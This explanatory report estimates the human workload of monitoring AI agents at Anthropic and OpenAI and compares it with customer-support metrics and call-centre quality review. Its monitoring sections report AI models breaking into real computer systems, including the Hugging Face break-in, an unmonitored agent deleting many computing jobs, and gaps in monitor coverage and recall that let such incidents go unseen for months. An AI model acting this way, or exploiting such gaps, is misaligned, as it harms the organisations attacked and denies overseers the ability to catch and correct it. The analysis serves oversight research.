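### What the companies have not published

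Neither company's figures include how long a case takes to review. Anthropic reports that in the four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. A reviewer might decide in minutes from a summary, but could need days to read the full record of such a run. The table shows what 50 cases a week would require under different assumptions.

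| Time per case | Hours a week | People working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5 | about one-eighth of a person |
| 1 hour | 50 | just over one |
| 8 hours | 400 | 10 |

The same published count could therefore represent a small part of one person's job or the work of a team of ten. The companies have not said how many people do this work. The published counts also do not show how many cases turned out to be real problems, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision of the alerts.

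Testing the monitors also takes time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours. At six minutes per case, Anthropic's reviewers would take 24 weeks to spend that long on their regular cases.

There is little evidence on recall. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but Tarre reports that OpenAI considers this test easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

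GovAI complained that Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person. The August report filled part of this gap. According to thezvi, the monitors caught most attacks, but in two of the tests the second stage discarded most of the correct flags.

The effect of losing real cases depends on whether the losses are random. Suppose a pipeline passes on 40% of real cases, and a model misbehaves in the same way five times. If each case has an independent chance of getting through, there is a 92% chance that a person will see at least one, but if the filter always discards that kind of behaviour, nobody will see any. thezvi worries that the misses may follow predictable patterns, as in the second scenario.

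GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of artificial attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share that the reviewer then escalates, and the delay before detection. These figures would show much more clearly whether the monitoring works, but not how many staff review cases or how many hours they spend on it.

Both companies' published figures also omit the number of unflagged interactions that people read. Anthropic's random samples go to another monitor. If staff read no unflagged interactions, the workload excludes the time an audit of them would take, and the errors it would find go unrecorded.

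Users also do some of the review. OpenAI has built a monitor for long-running work that can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. If the alert is false, the user tells the model to carry on. A count of cases sent to the safety team would not include this review.

### How low coverage makes review look cheap

Monitoring only a small random sample of traffic saves review labour, but only because the monitor misses most harmful interactions. If the example service ran its first monitor on a random 0.2% of traffic, it would get about two flags a day instead of 1,009, and people could review them in 12 minutes. But the monitor would find only about one of the roughly 560 harmful interactions that occurred every 56 days. Reviewers would still spend about 11 hours for each harmful interaction they found, the same as at full coverage.

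Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems. According to ai.rud.is, all of these incidents occurred in traffic of which the monitor sampled 0.2%. At the time, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its tests, although it monitored some high-risk ones in real time.

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved six runs. A monitor that samples whole runs at a rate of 0.2% has about a 1.2% chance of reading at least one of the six. If it instead samples individual exchanges at the same rate, it has a 63% chance of reading at least one exchange from a run of 500, though it might have to judge the whole run from that one exchange. Anthropic found the incidents only when it later searched its records.

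The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not discover it until August. In its February Risk Report, which covered the same model, the company wrote that neither its AI monitors nor its employees had found any action in actual use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. That statement may well have been correct, since the January incident happened during a test.

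An unmonitored agent creates no work for the monitoring team until someone notices the damage. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned about one such agent when it deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it has no monitoring record. In February the company also did not monitor the use of its Claude Gov models, which run on classified networks for users with security clearances.

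OpenAI's coverage is much higher. Its monitoring covers more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from custom or local set-ups. But this figure describes coding agents in standard use, whereas OpenAI's most serious known incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, began during an internal test.

Higher coverage doesn't guarantee detection either. Anthropic later ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three main incidents and caught two of them. A separate set of monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

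By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. The figure of 50 cases a week comes from a report covering events up to mid-July, so it probably predates this change. Extending coverage from 0.2% to 100% would multiply the flags from that traffic by about 500 if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Without more reviewers or stricter filters, people would then read a smaller share of the flags.

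### Sudden work after an incident

The workload of monitoring can rise sharply from one week to the next. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching its own records two days later. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It then had to notify its testing partner and the three affected organisations, one of which it was still trying to reach a week after the discovery.

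Software made that speed possible, but the first search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including training tasks, helper agents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered these for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then took a closer look at the 9.2 million transcripts that had such signs, about 1.9% of the total.

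Those 9.2 million transcripts are about as many as the monitors normally flag in 92 weeks. At 50 cases a week, people would have needed roughly 3,500 years to read them. The most serious cases the search found were the seven runs in the four known incidents, fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. No company could staff such a search with people, so its result depends on whether Claude recognised the serious cases.

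A narrower search creates much less work. After Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for outside contractors, it ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to ai.rud.is, the classifier flagged only 62 transcripts that weren't deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse among them. At six minutes each, one person would need about six hours to read all 62.

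Outside investigators can also face more material than they can read. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent staff to OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also could not question the model involved or examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly.

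Fixing problems after an incident also creates work for human reviewers. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them. When training is waiting on review, a shortage of reviewers delays the company's main work, which gives the company a strong reason to rush the reviewers.

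Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They argue that investigations would start faster if the evaluators already had access and knew the systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement. Embedding evaluators would turn some of the sudden work of investigations into permanent work, and the evaluators could check how company staff handle the flags they receive.

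## What do deflection and cost per interaction measure in customer support?

AI companies have published very little about how much work their monitoring leaves for people. Companies that use AI to answer customers' questions publish far more, partly because the savings appeal to investors and to buyers of the software. Two common measures are the deflection rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff, and the cost per interaction, the spending on a channel divided by the number of contacts it handled. Either can improve while service gets worse, and both tend to exaggerate how much human work the AI saves.

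### Two ways to count the same 100 customers

Suppose 100 customers contact a shop, and an AI system answers all of them first. It passes 40 on to staff and handles the other 60 itself, so the deflection rate is 60%. Of those 60, 15 come back later and reach staff because the AI's answer didn't help, and another 10 give up without telling anyone. The remaining 35 get what they need from the AI, so its resolution rate (the share of contacts in which it solves the problem) is 35%.

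The 10 who gave up are the hardest to find in the shop's records. Some closed the chat in irritation, and others believed a wrong answer. If the AI wrongly tells a customer that the shop doesn't take back sale items, the customer may say thanks and leave, and the chat looks like a success. A confident wrong answer is probably harder to spot than a hesitant one, because it gives the customer less reason to ask for a person.

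Repeat contacts reveal some failures, but only if the shop links the second contact to the first. That is hard when a customer chats on a phone on Monday and emails on Thursday.

### What vendors count as a resolution

Companies that sell AI support often charge for each resolution, so how they define a resolution affects their income. Fin, an AI support agent from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) explains that a customer can confirm a resolution with a reply such as "that helped". Fin also assumes a resolution when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A chat that a frustrated customer leaves this way therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat to staff. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the chat counts as abandoned and costs nothing.

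The rule for customers who give up before reaching staff is harder to defend. A shop can set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to staff. If a customer asks for a person and gives up when Fin asks for details, Fin still counts the chat as resolved and charges for it.

Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even months later. A user of Intercom's forum pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that this rule misses people who email or call instead. In the example above, the shop would owe about $45 if all 15 returning customers reopened their chats but about $59 if they all phoned, even though the AI would have solved the same number of problems.

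Zendesk, another vendor, adds a check by an AI model. According to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, its basic messaging product waits for 72 hours of silence and then uses the model to check whether the answer was relevant. This should catch answers that missed the question, but it can pass a relevant answer that is false, such as a wrong statement of the returns policy. In Zendesk's advanced product, a model checks whether the AI met the request. This check uses only the text of the conversation and runs by default two hours after the first message, so it can't show whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also counts visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions.

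The vendor Fin warns in *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* of a conflict of interest when a vendor's AI handles a conversation and then decides whether it succeeded, especially if the vendor bills on the result. Fin's recommended remedy includes its own quality score, which also comes from Fin's AI. Customers can get some further detail from Fin's reports, as Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists deflection, confirmed resolutions and assumed resolutions as separate measures.

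A resolution rate can depend heavily on how a vendor counts customers who go silent. Jovanović, in *The AI resolution rate gap*, recounted 29,003 conversations from October 2025 to August 2026 at Outlearn, a small vendor that competes with Fin and Zendesk. The AI closed 45.9% of them without human help and handed 5.7% to staff. In the remaining 48.4%, the customer left or stopped replying. If Outlearn also counted all of those as resolved, its rate would be 94.3%.

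Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' numbers look inflated, and its own strict figure is not fully verified either. The 45.9% are conversations that the AI agent closed, and Outlearn doesn't publish how many of those customers confirmed that they got help. About 31% of the conversations came from a single month. Still, the recount shows that changing the definition alone can double a resolution rate.

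Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve vendors in September 2026. Ten published a resolution rate, ranging from 60% to 98%. Only three of the ten defined a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations behind the percentage. Three advertised a maximum ("up to 98%") rather than an average. A buyer therefore can't rank these products by their published rates. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* calls 60% to 80% a good rate for an established system in 2026, but that range calls for the same caution because Fin sells such a system and counts a customer's silence as a resolution.

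### What the 100 customers cost

A shop can estimate its blended cost, meaning the average cost per original contact once AI and staff share the work, as follows:

blended cost = AI cost + (share handed over + share returning) × relative length of human cases × ordinary human cost

Suppose each AI contact costs $1 and an ordinary human one costs $6. All 100 customers start with the AI, which costs $100. Staff handle the 40 cases it passed on and the 15 customers who came back, 55 in all. These cases take 20% longer than the old average, because the AI has kept the easy questions and some customers have to explain their problem again. The blended cost is:

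$1 + (0.40 + 0.15) × 1.2 × $6 = $4.96

Without the AI it was $6, so the shop saves about 17%. Staff do the work of 55 × 1.2 = 66 ordinary cases, so human work falls by 34%, although the AI deflected 60% of contacts. Returning customers reduce the saving in work from 60% to 45%, and longer cases reduce it further to 34%. The human part of this formula is like the term for escalated cases in the equation for monitoring hours, with returning customers added.

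At these prices, the AI lowers total costs only if at least 31 of every 100 customers never need staff. The length of the remaining cases affects costs nearly as much. Intercom argues that Fin can save staff time by gathering information and completing steps before it hands a case over. If that made the cases staff handle 10% shorter than before instead of 20% longer, human work would fall by about half and total costs by 34%.

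Cost per interaction gives a different result because it counts the 15 return visits as extra contacts. The table assumes that staff solve every case they handle, before and after the shop adopts the AI.

| | Staff only | AI and staff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $600 | $496 | −17% |
| Contacts handled | 100 | 115 | +15% |
| Cost per interaction | $6.00 | $4.31 | −28% |
| Problems solved | 100 | 90 | −10% |
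| Cost per resolution | $6.00 | $5.51 | −8% |

The cost of solving a problem falls by only 8%, less than a third of the fall in cost per interaction. If some customers had to ask the AI twice to get an answer, each extra $1 chat would lower the cost per interaction further while raising total spending.

Comparing the two channels directly is even more misleading. The AI costs $1 per contact and staff now cost $7.20, but the AI solved only 35 problems for its $100, or $2.86 per solved problem. Staff also cost more partly because they get the harder cases.

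### Klarna's savings and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has published some of the best-known figures. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said the average conversation had shortened from 11 minutes to two, which could mean that customers got answers faster or that they gave up sooner. It also said repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, which is better evidence because it concerns whether problems stayed solved.

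CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 two years later, a drop of 40%. Because transactions are different from support contacts, the cost per transaction would fall if shoppers used Klarna more often without having more problems, even if every contact cost as much as before.

Total spending fell too, but much of the decline came before the assistant. Fintech Takes, citing Klarna's filing for its stock market listing, reports that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Klarna launched the assistant in February 2024, after $47 million of the $84 million fall had already happened. Other measures must explain at least that part, possibly the freeze on hiring customer service staff that Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth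 surges* describes.

In May 2025 Klarna said it had gone back to hiring human agents. According to Quartz, service quality had declined and customers were dissatisfied. Yet Klarna had said in its first-quarter results that year that customer satisfaction held steady after it introduced the assistant. Both can be true because most support questions are simple, so average satisfaction can hold steady while the minority of customers with difficult problems get much worse service.

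Klarna kept using the assistant. CXM (2025) reports from the company's November earnings call that the AI was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved around $60 million. The agent figures are Klarna's estimates of the staff it would otherwise have needed, not a count of jobs cut. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that Klarna's workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 by 2024, but that figure covers the whole company, so it isn't a count of support jobs cut either.

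Other companies also want more people for the difficult cases. Kinsta's community manager told CX Dive that the company, which hosts WordPress websites, is hiring more support staff. Its customers can add software and change code without understanding either, so their sites break in many different ways. Customers often can't say what they did, and part of what they pay for is a person who can quickly work it out.

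### Salesforce's help site

Salesforce sells AI support agents under the name Agentforce and uses one on its own help site. Salesforce (2026) said in June that the agent had handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them. Salesforce now reports more than five million conversations and a resolution rate of just over 63% on the site. If both rates were cumulative and based on the same definition of resolution, the agent would have resolved only about 20% of the 700,000 conversations between the two reports. A drop that sharp is unlikely, so Salesforce probably calculated the two rates differently.

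An earlier claim was even higher, at 85%. CX Today's *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* reports that the remaining 15% went to a human. These figures include no separate category for customers who gave up, so the 85% appears to be a deflection rate.

Salesforce's published handoff rates also conflict. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge of the help site, said in *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations* that the share of conversations passed to staff had fallen from 26% at launch to 5%. VentureBeat reported that the company first celebrated a 1% rate, then raised it to 5% because customers got better outcomes. The two accounts may describe different periods or ways of counting. If about 5% of conversations still reach staff and the agent resolves 63% to 70%, then between a quarter and a third are neither resolved by the agent nor passed to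 staff.

A high deflection rate may also save staff little work if the customers would never have contacted them. VentureBeat's headline put the reduction in Salesforce's support load at 5%. Salesforce says its staff receive about two million requests a year, so 5% would be around 100,000. CX Today reported that the agent handled 30,000 conversations a week, which would be about 1.6 million a year, or roughly 16 for each request it spared the staff. These figures come from different dates, so the ratio is rough. The help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, and many people who now ask the agent would probably have searched the site instead.

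Salesforce charges other companies $2 per resolution, with no fee if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* notes that nobody has independently audited the 70% and that Salesforce didn't say what period it covers. It advises buyers to ask how many customers reopen a case or make contact again, broken down by type of problem. A buyer could use those numbers for the "share returning" in the blended-cost formula. None of Salesforce's published rates gives that share.

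### Fin's rising average

Fin's rate is an average over many companies. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), published in March, reported a rate of 67% and more than 7,000 teams using the product. In June, CX Foundation (2026) reported two million resolutions a week and over 12,000 customers. Salesforce (2026) gave an average of 76% when it completed its purchase of Fin in September.

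That is a rise of nine percentage points in six months, faster than the one point or so a month that Intercom had been reporting. Fin may have improved faster, or the new customers may have had easier questions. An average of companies' rates can also differ a lot from the share of all conversations that Fin resolves if small shops with simple questions count as much as large ones.

In March Intercom also began charging for "outcomes", which include cases where Fin does some of the work and then passes the customer to staff as planned. Intercom argues, reasonably, that a disputed payment may need a person's approval and that Fin's preparation has value. But a company that counted every outcome it paid for as a deflected contact would overstate how much work Fin had saved its staff.

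### Will AI support become more expensive than people?

In January 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner forecast that generative AI in customer service would cost over $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost in consumer support. Gartner (2026) expects this because data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors are moving from subsidised growth to profit, and companies are giving AI more complex problems, which need more computing and expensive specialists. Its analyst Patrick Quinlan concludes that full automation will be too expensive for most organisations.

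Fin's $0.99 and Salesforce's $2 are well below $3, but a vendor's fee is only part of the cost. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists other costs, including links to customer databases, monitoring, audits and staff for the cases the AI can't finish. One technology executive Clark interviewed thinks Gartner's figure includes quality supervision and handling AI failures, which would make human labour part of the rising cost of AI.

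Clark also gives reasons to doubt the comparison. Offshore support can cost less than $3 per resolution in wages, but that figure often leaves out managers, training, quality checks and replacing people who quit. Offshore staff may also handle more routine requests than the AI does. Matt Nalley, who works for an outsourcing company and so has little reason to favour AI, expects AI to almost always remain cheaper for simple, repetitive requests. Gidi Adlersberg, a manager at AudioCodes, argues that faster and better service can bring in more sales, which could justify a higher cost, but he offers no measurements.

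Nalley's objection seems the strongest. Gartner gives a single figure, $3, for work that varies enormously, and its public statement doesn't include the calculation. A company that leaves password resets to a cheap model and sends disputed payments to people would pay little for most AI resolutions, even if the hardest ones cost far more than $3.

Whether $3 is too much also depends on what the company pays its staff. In the example with 100 customers, suppose the shop pays $3 for each of the 45 who don't return, and nothing for the rest. If staff cost $6 per ordinary case, adding the AI lowers total costs by 11.5%. If the shop used offshore staff at $2.50 per ordinary case, adding the AI would raise total costs from $250 to $300.

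Gartner also expects laws guaranteeing access to a person to increase the number of contacts staff handle by 30% by 2028, because many customers will skip the AI. In the example, staff would handle 71.5 cases instead of 55. If the extra cases took as long as the others, human work would be only 14% lower than without the AI, and at the original prices the total cost would be about $598, almost exactly what the shop paid before adopting the AI. The true effect would probably be smaller, since many customers who skipped the AI would have easy questions that staff could answer quickly.

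## How far do support results carry over to AI monitoring?

Most published figures on customer support come from companies that sell AI or have publicly committed to it. A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gives firmer evidence of how human work changes when an AI agent takes over part of it. The experiment also resembles AI monitoring, because an AI agent served the customers, software checked for problems, and people stepped in when something went wrong.

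### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. One of the researchers works for Alibaba. The data cover 680,676 chats in August 2024. In the first half of the month, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent on some of their chats, and the other 345 carried on as before.

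Alibaba let the agent handle only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Two programs monitored the agent's chats, one to detect frustration in the customer's messages and the other to detect requests the agent couldn't handle. When either raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also follow the chats themselves and take over before an alarm.

In the chats suitable for the agent, the average duration fell by about 15%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of these chats that led to another contact about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant, so the agent may well have left slightly more problems unsolved.

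The chats that supervising workers handled themselves also became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched to other customers less often. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

To find out when human help worked, the researchers compared 11,069 of the supervised chats with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled from start to finish. In 65% of the supervised chats, a person took over. The table shows how each group differed from its matches.

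| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

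Wang and colleagues estimated durations on a logarithmic scale, so their coefficient of −0.646 for the first group means those chats were about 48% shorter.

When the problem was technical, people fully made up for the agent's failure, although the chats took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone were no more likely to come back, but they gave much lower ratings. The researchers suspect these customers disliked the way the agent communicated. Only 17% of chats received a rating, so the views of most customers are unknown.

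### How much work was left for people?

Chats that people took over lasted on average about 23% longer than comparable chats that a person handled from the start. The 20% assumed in the example of the shop with 100 customers therefore looks reasonable.

Part of the difference is probably there because these cases were harder. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message. A problem that later turned out to be complicated would have taken a person longer even without the agent. For the same reason, the chats that the agent finished alone were probably easier than their matches. Whatever the cause, a manager who plans staffing with the old average time per case will hire too few people for the cases that remain.

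Duration includes the agent's part of the chat, so it isn't the same as labour. Workers handled about 65% of the exchanges in technical takeovers, 60% in takeovers they chose themselves, and 43% when the customer was frustrated. If workers ignored each chat until they took over, and every exchange took equally long, their work on chats suitable for the agent fell by about half. That overstates the reduction, since people usually type more slowly than software. If they instead watched the agent as closely as they would have worked on their own chats, their work fell by only about 15%, the same as the duration. The study did not measure the time spent on supervision.

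Either way, the saving was small for the operation as a whole, since halving the work on 5.8% of chats would remove about 3% of all chat work. The experiment also doesn't show that Alibaba could have managed with fewer workers. The platform kept assigning chats the same way, and supervising workers still had about three chats open at a time. They seem to have spent the time they saved on their other customers.

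Late takeovers were the least successful. The published averages imply that workers joined frustrated customers after roughly seven exchanges with the agent, compared with three or four in the other takeovers. The workers sent about nine messages instead of ten, asked fewer useful questions and offered slightly worse solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought these chats were lost. But the differences in effort are modest, so the customers' mood may explain more of the poor results.

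An AI monitor that raises the alarm late creates a similar problem, because the reviewer has a longer record to read and less chance of preventing harm. At Taobao, workers who were following the chats started about a fifth of all takeovers themselves, before the software raised an alarm. People who review an AI system's work only after the fact can't step in early like this.

The AI agent in the Alibaba experiment dates from 2024, and newer ones can do much more. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that the systems are improving but that complete automation of customer service is still far off. Fin's reported average resolution rate of 76% in September 2026 suggests considerable progress since the experiment, but the figure comes from a vendor that counts some customers who don't reply as successes.

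Independent field evidence is older or tests something else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a larger Alibaba experiment, with 5,940 new workers and about 2.56 million chats, but it took place in early 2024 and the AI only assisted the workers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes another randomised experiment, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas. According to Wang and colleagues, AI help in that experiment made replies faster and customers happier in some chats, but worked poorly when an earlier failure had to be put right. This fits the results for frustrated customers at Taobao.

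More recent evidence may come from *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a registered set of experiments scheduled for March to October 2026. It compares AI agents with human workers, but hired students play the customers. Students following a script have less reason to get angry than people who are missing a refund, so the results may not apply well to the hardest chats.

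### Matching the measures

Each of the main support measures has a rough counterpart in monitoring.

| Customer support | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Contacts that never reach staff (deflection) | Interactions that software clears without a person |
| Problems solved (resolution) | Cleared interactions that really were harmless |
| Repeat contacts | Later incidents |
| Cost per contact | Cost per interaction monitored |
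| Cost per resolution | Cost per real error found |

Automatic clearance is an even weaker measure than deflection, because a monitor that never flagged anything would clear 100% of interactions. At the example service, which has a million interactions a day, 10 of them harmful, the two checks leave about 29 cases for people to review, so software clears 99.997%.

The percentage of cleared interactions that are harmless isn't a very useful measure of a monitor, because it barely changes when the monitor misses more harmful ones. The two checks miss about 1.5 of the 10 harmful interactions each day, so 99.9999% of what they clear is harmless. If they missed all 10, the figure would still be 99.999%. A support manager can learn a lot from the difference between a 60% and a 70% resolution rate, but the operator of a monitor needs to know its recall, which is the share of harmful interactions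 it catches.

Customer surveys have a similar gap. Fox News reports that in an audit of the US Social Security Administration's telephone line, about 87% of callers who answered a survey said the first contact had resolved their issue, but the survey covered only callers who had reached an employee. Precision likewise leaves out the errors that the monitor never flagged.

Repeat contacts give support departments quick feedback. At Taobao, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, so a change for the worse could show up within days. Incidents caused by errors that monitoring missed are a much slower signal. If one in 100 of the example service's missed errors eventually caused an incident that someone noticed, the service would learn of about five a year. If recall fell by half, the number would rise to about 21 a year, or one every two and a half weeks, and the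 operator could take months to be sure that something had changed. Anthropic took more than six months to find the fourth of its known break-ins.

The cost per real error found is the most useful of these measures for judging how well an operator uses its reviewers. At the example service, the second check cuts it from about $3,400 to about $100. The cost per review stays at $30, so it doesn't reflect the improvement.

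But the cost per error found can also rise because the AI system has become safer. If harmful interactions fell from 10 a day to one, the cost of finding each would rise from $100 to about $730, because reviewers would still have to read about 20 false alarms a day. An operator could also lower the cost by sending reviewers only the most obvious cases, which would let more errors through. Cost per error is therefore meaningful only alongside recall and the number of errors.

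### Errors that nobody reports

A customer with an unsolved problem usually has a reason to come back. *Controls over the Social Security Administration's National 800-number Service* (2023), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, describes a caller who was waiting for a $67,000 payment. Over about a year, staff asked other offices eight times to deal with it. The offices closed all eight requests, most within a day or so, before the agency paid. A manager who counted closed requests would have counted all eight as finished work, and the problem stayed visible only because the caller kept getting in touch.

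This case was extreme, but the pattern was common enough for the auditors to study it separately. They examined 40 cases in which offices had closed several requests about the same issue. People had called two to 12 times, and the agency took an average of 235 days to resolve their problems.

Many of the errors that AI monitors look for produce no complaint from the user. A user who gets help with building a weapon is satisfied with the answer. An agent that copies data to the wrong place may report that it finished its task, and its user may believe it. Looking for frustrated customers, as one of Taobao's two alarm programs did, would not help find harmful requests that succeeded.

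Support failures are also far more common than harmful interactions. The 43% repeat-contact rate at Taobao is 43,000 times the example service's rate of harmful interactions. Not every repeat contact means the first chat failed, but a support department still has plenty of failures to learn from. Most of them cost a few dollars of staff time and lose some goodwill, so the average cost is a sensible guide to spending. In monitoring, however, a few severe cases may account for most of the harm.

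Some monitored errors are also deliberate. Attackers word their messages to defeat the software that reads them, and they try something else when a method stops working. Customers rarely do this, except when attempting refund fraud. A support agent's resolution rate last month is therefore a fairly good forecast for this month, as long as the products and customers stay the same, but a monitor's recall can fall suddenly when attackers discover a new method.

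For these reasons, support results are a better guide to how long the remaining cases take than to how many cases a monitor can safely clear. Even so, longer cases can add little to the total review time. If the example service's 29 remaining cases each took 23% longer than the assumed six minutes, reviewers would spend about 3.6 hours a day instead of 2.9. Without the second check, they would spend 101 hours. Filtering out false alarms matters far more than the extra minutes per case, provided that it doesn't discard too many real errors.

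### Quality checks in call centres

Call centres also do a kind of review that is closer to AI monitoring. Supervisors listen to a sample of calls, usually after they end, and judge how well the worker handled them. The reviewer doesn't serve the customer, and most of the calls have no problems.

The usual estimate is that people review less than 5% of conversations. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) both give this figure. McKinsey is a consultancy and the three researchers come from Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, so both have some interest in making it look as if manual review covers little.

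Practitioners' accounts suggest that the true share is often well below 5%. In Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed*, the only quality reviewer at a 50-desk call centre reports checking 15 calls per worker each month. With one worker per desk, that is 750 calls a month. Even with no other duties, a reviewer working 160 hours a month would have under 13 minutes for each call. If each worker took 1,000 calls a month, an invented but plausible number, the reviewer would check 1.5% of them.

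The Social Security audit has the most reliable figures. The agency's rules called for managers to observe at least three calls per worker each month, but managers fell short in every month the auditors checked, observing 103,919 calls in 16 months. The telephone line's workers handled about 58 million calls over a partly overlapping period of two years, so managers heard roughly 0.3% of calls. Meeting the target for all of the roughly 4,600 workers would have raised that to only about 0.6%.

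The auditors listened again to 200 of the observed calls and found errors in 30. Managers had missed seven of these, including four of the ten breaches of the rules that protect callers' personal information. If 15% of all calls had an error, workers made mistakes in about 5.8 million calls during those 16 months. Managers, who found errors in 11.5% of the calls they observed, would have caught about 12,000 of them, or one in 500. These estimates are rough because the calls managers chose to observe may not have been typical.

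A sample this small can't catch most mistakes, but it is useful because workers have habits, and a manager who hears a few bad calls can coach the worker to do better on the rest. Sampling may work even better for common faults in an AI system, because one model may repeat the same fault in many conversations and a developer can correct it for all of them at once. The telephone line had thousands of workers with different habits.

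Rare faults take far more review to find. If people read 0.3% of the example service's interactions, they would spend 300 hours a day reviewing 3,000 of them. If 15% of interactions contained errors, reviewers would find 450 a day. If 10 per million were harmful, they would find about one every 33 days, after nearly 10,000 hours of reading.

Language models can now score every call, but they make errors of their own. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details that should not affect the score, such as the worker's name, and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped. The rate was between 5.4% and 13.0%, depending on the model. It reached 16.4% when the model also saw scores from the worker's earlier reviews. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

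When two versions of a call deserve the same verdict but get opposite ones, one verdict must be wrong, so the models misjudged at least 2.7% to 6.5% of the versions. McKinsey reports that a financial company's AI scoring was more than 90% accurate, but nearly one judgement in ten could still have been wrong. By comparison, the first monitor at the example service wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless interactions. An AI monitor looking for a deleted database might do better than call-centre software, which has to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a worker acknowledged the customer's concern.

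Scoring every call can also create more work for people. If software scored all 50,000 monthly calls at the 50-desk centre and flagged 5% of them, the reviewer would have 2,500 calls to check instead of 750. The centre could save labour by relying on the scores without checking them, but mistakes could then hurt workers' pay and chances of promotion.

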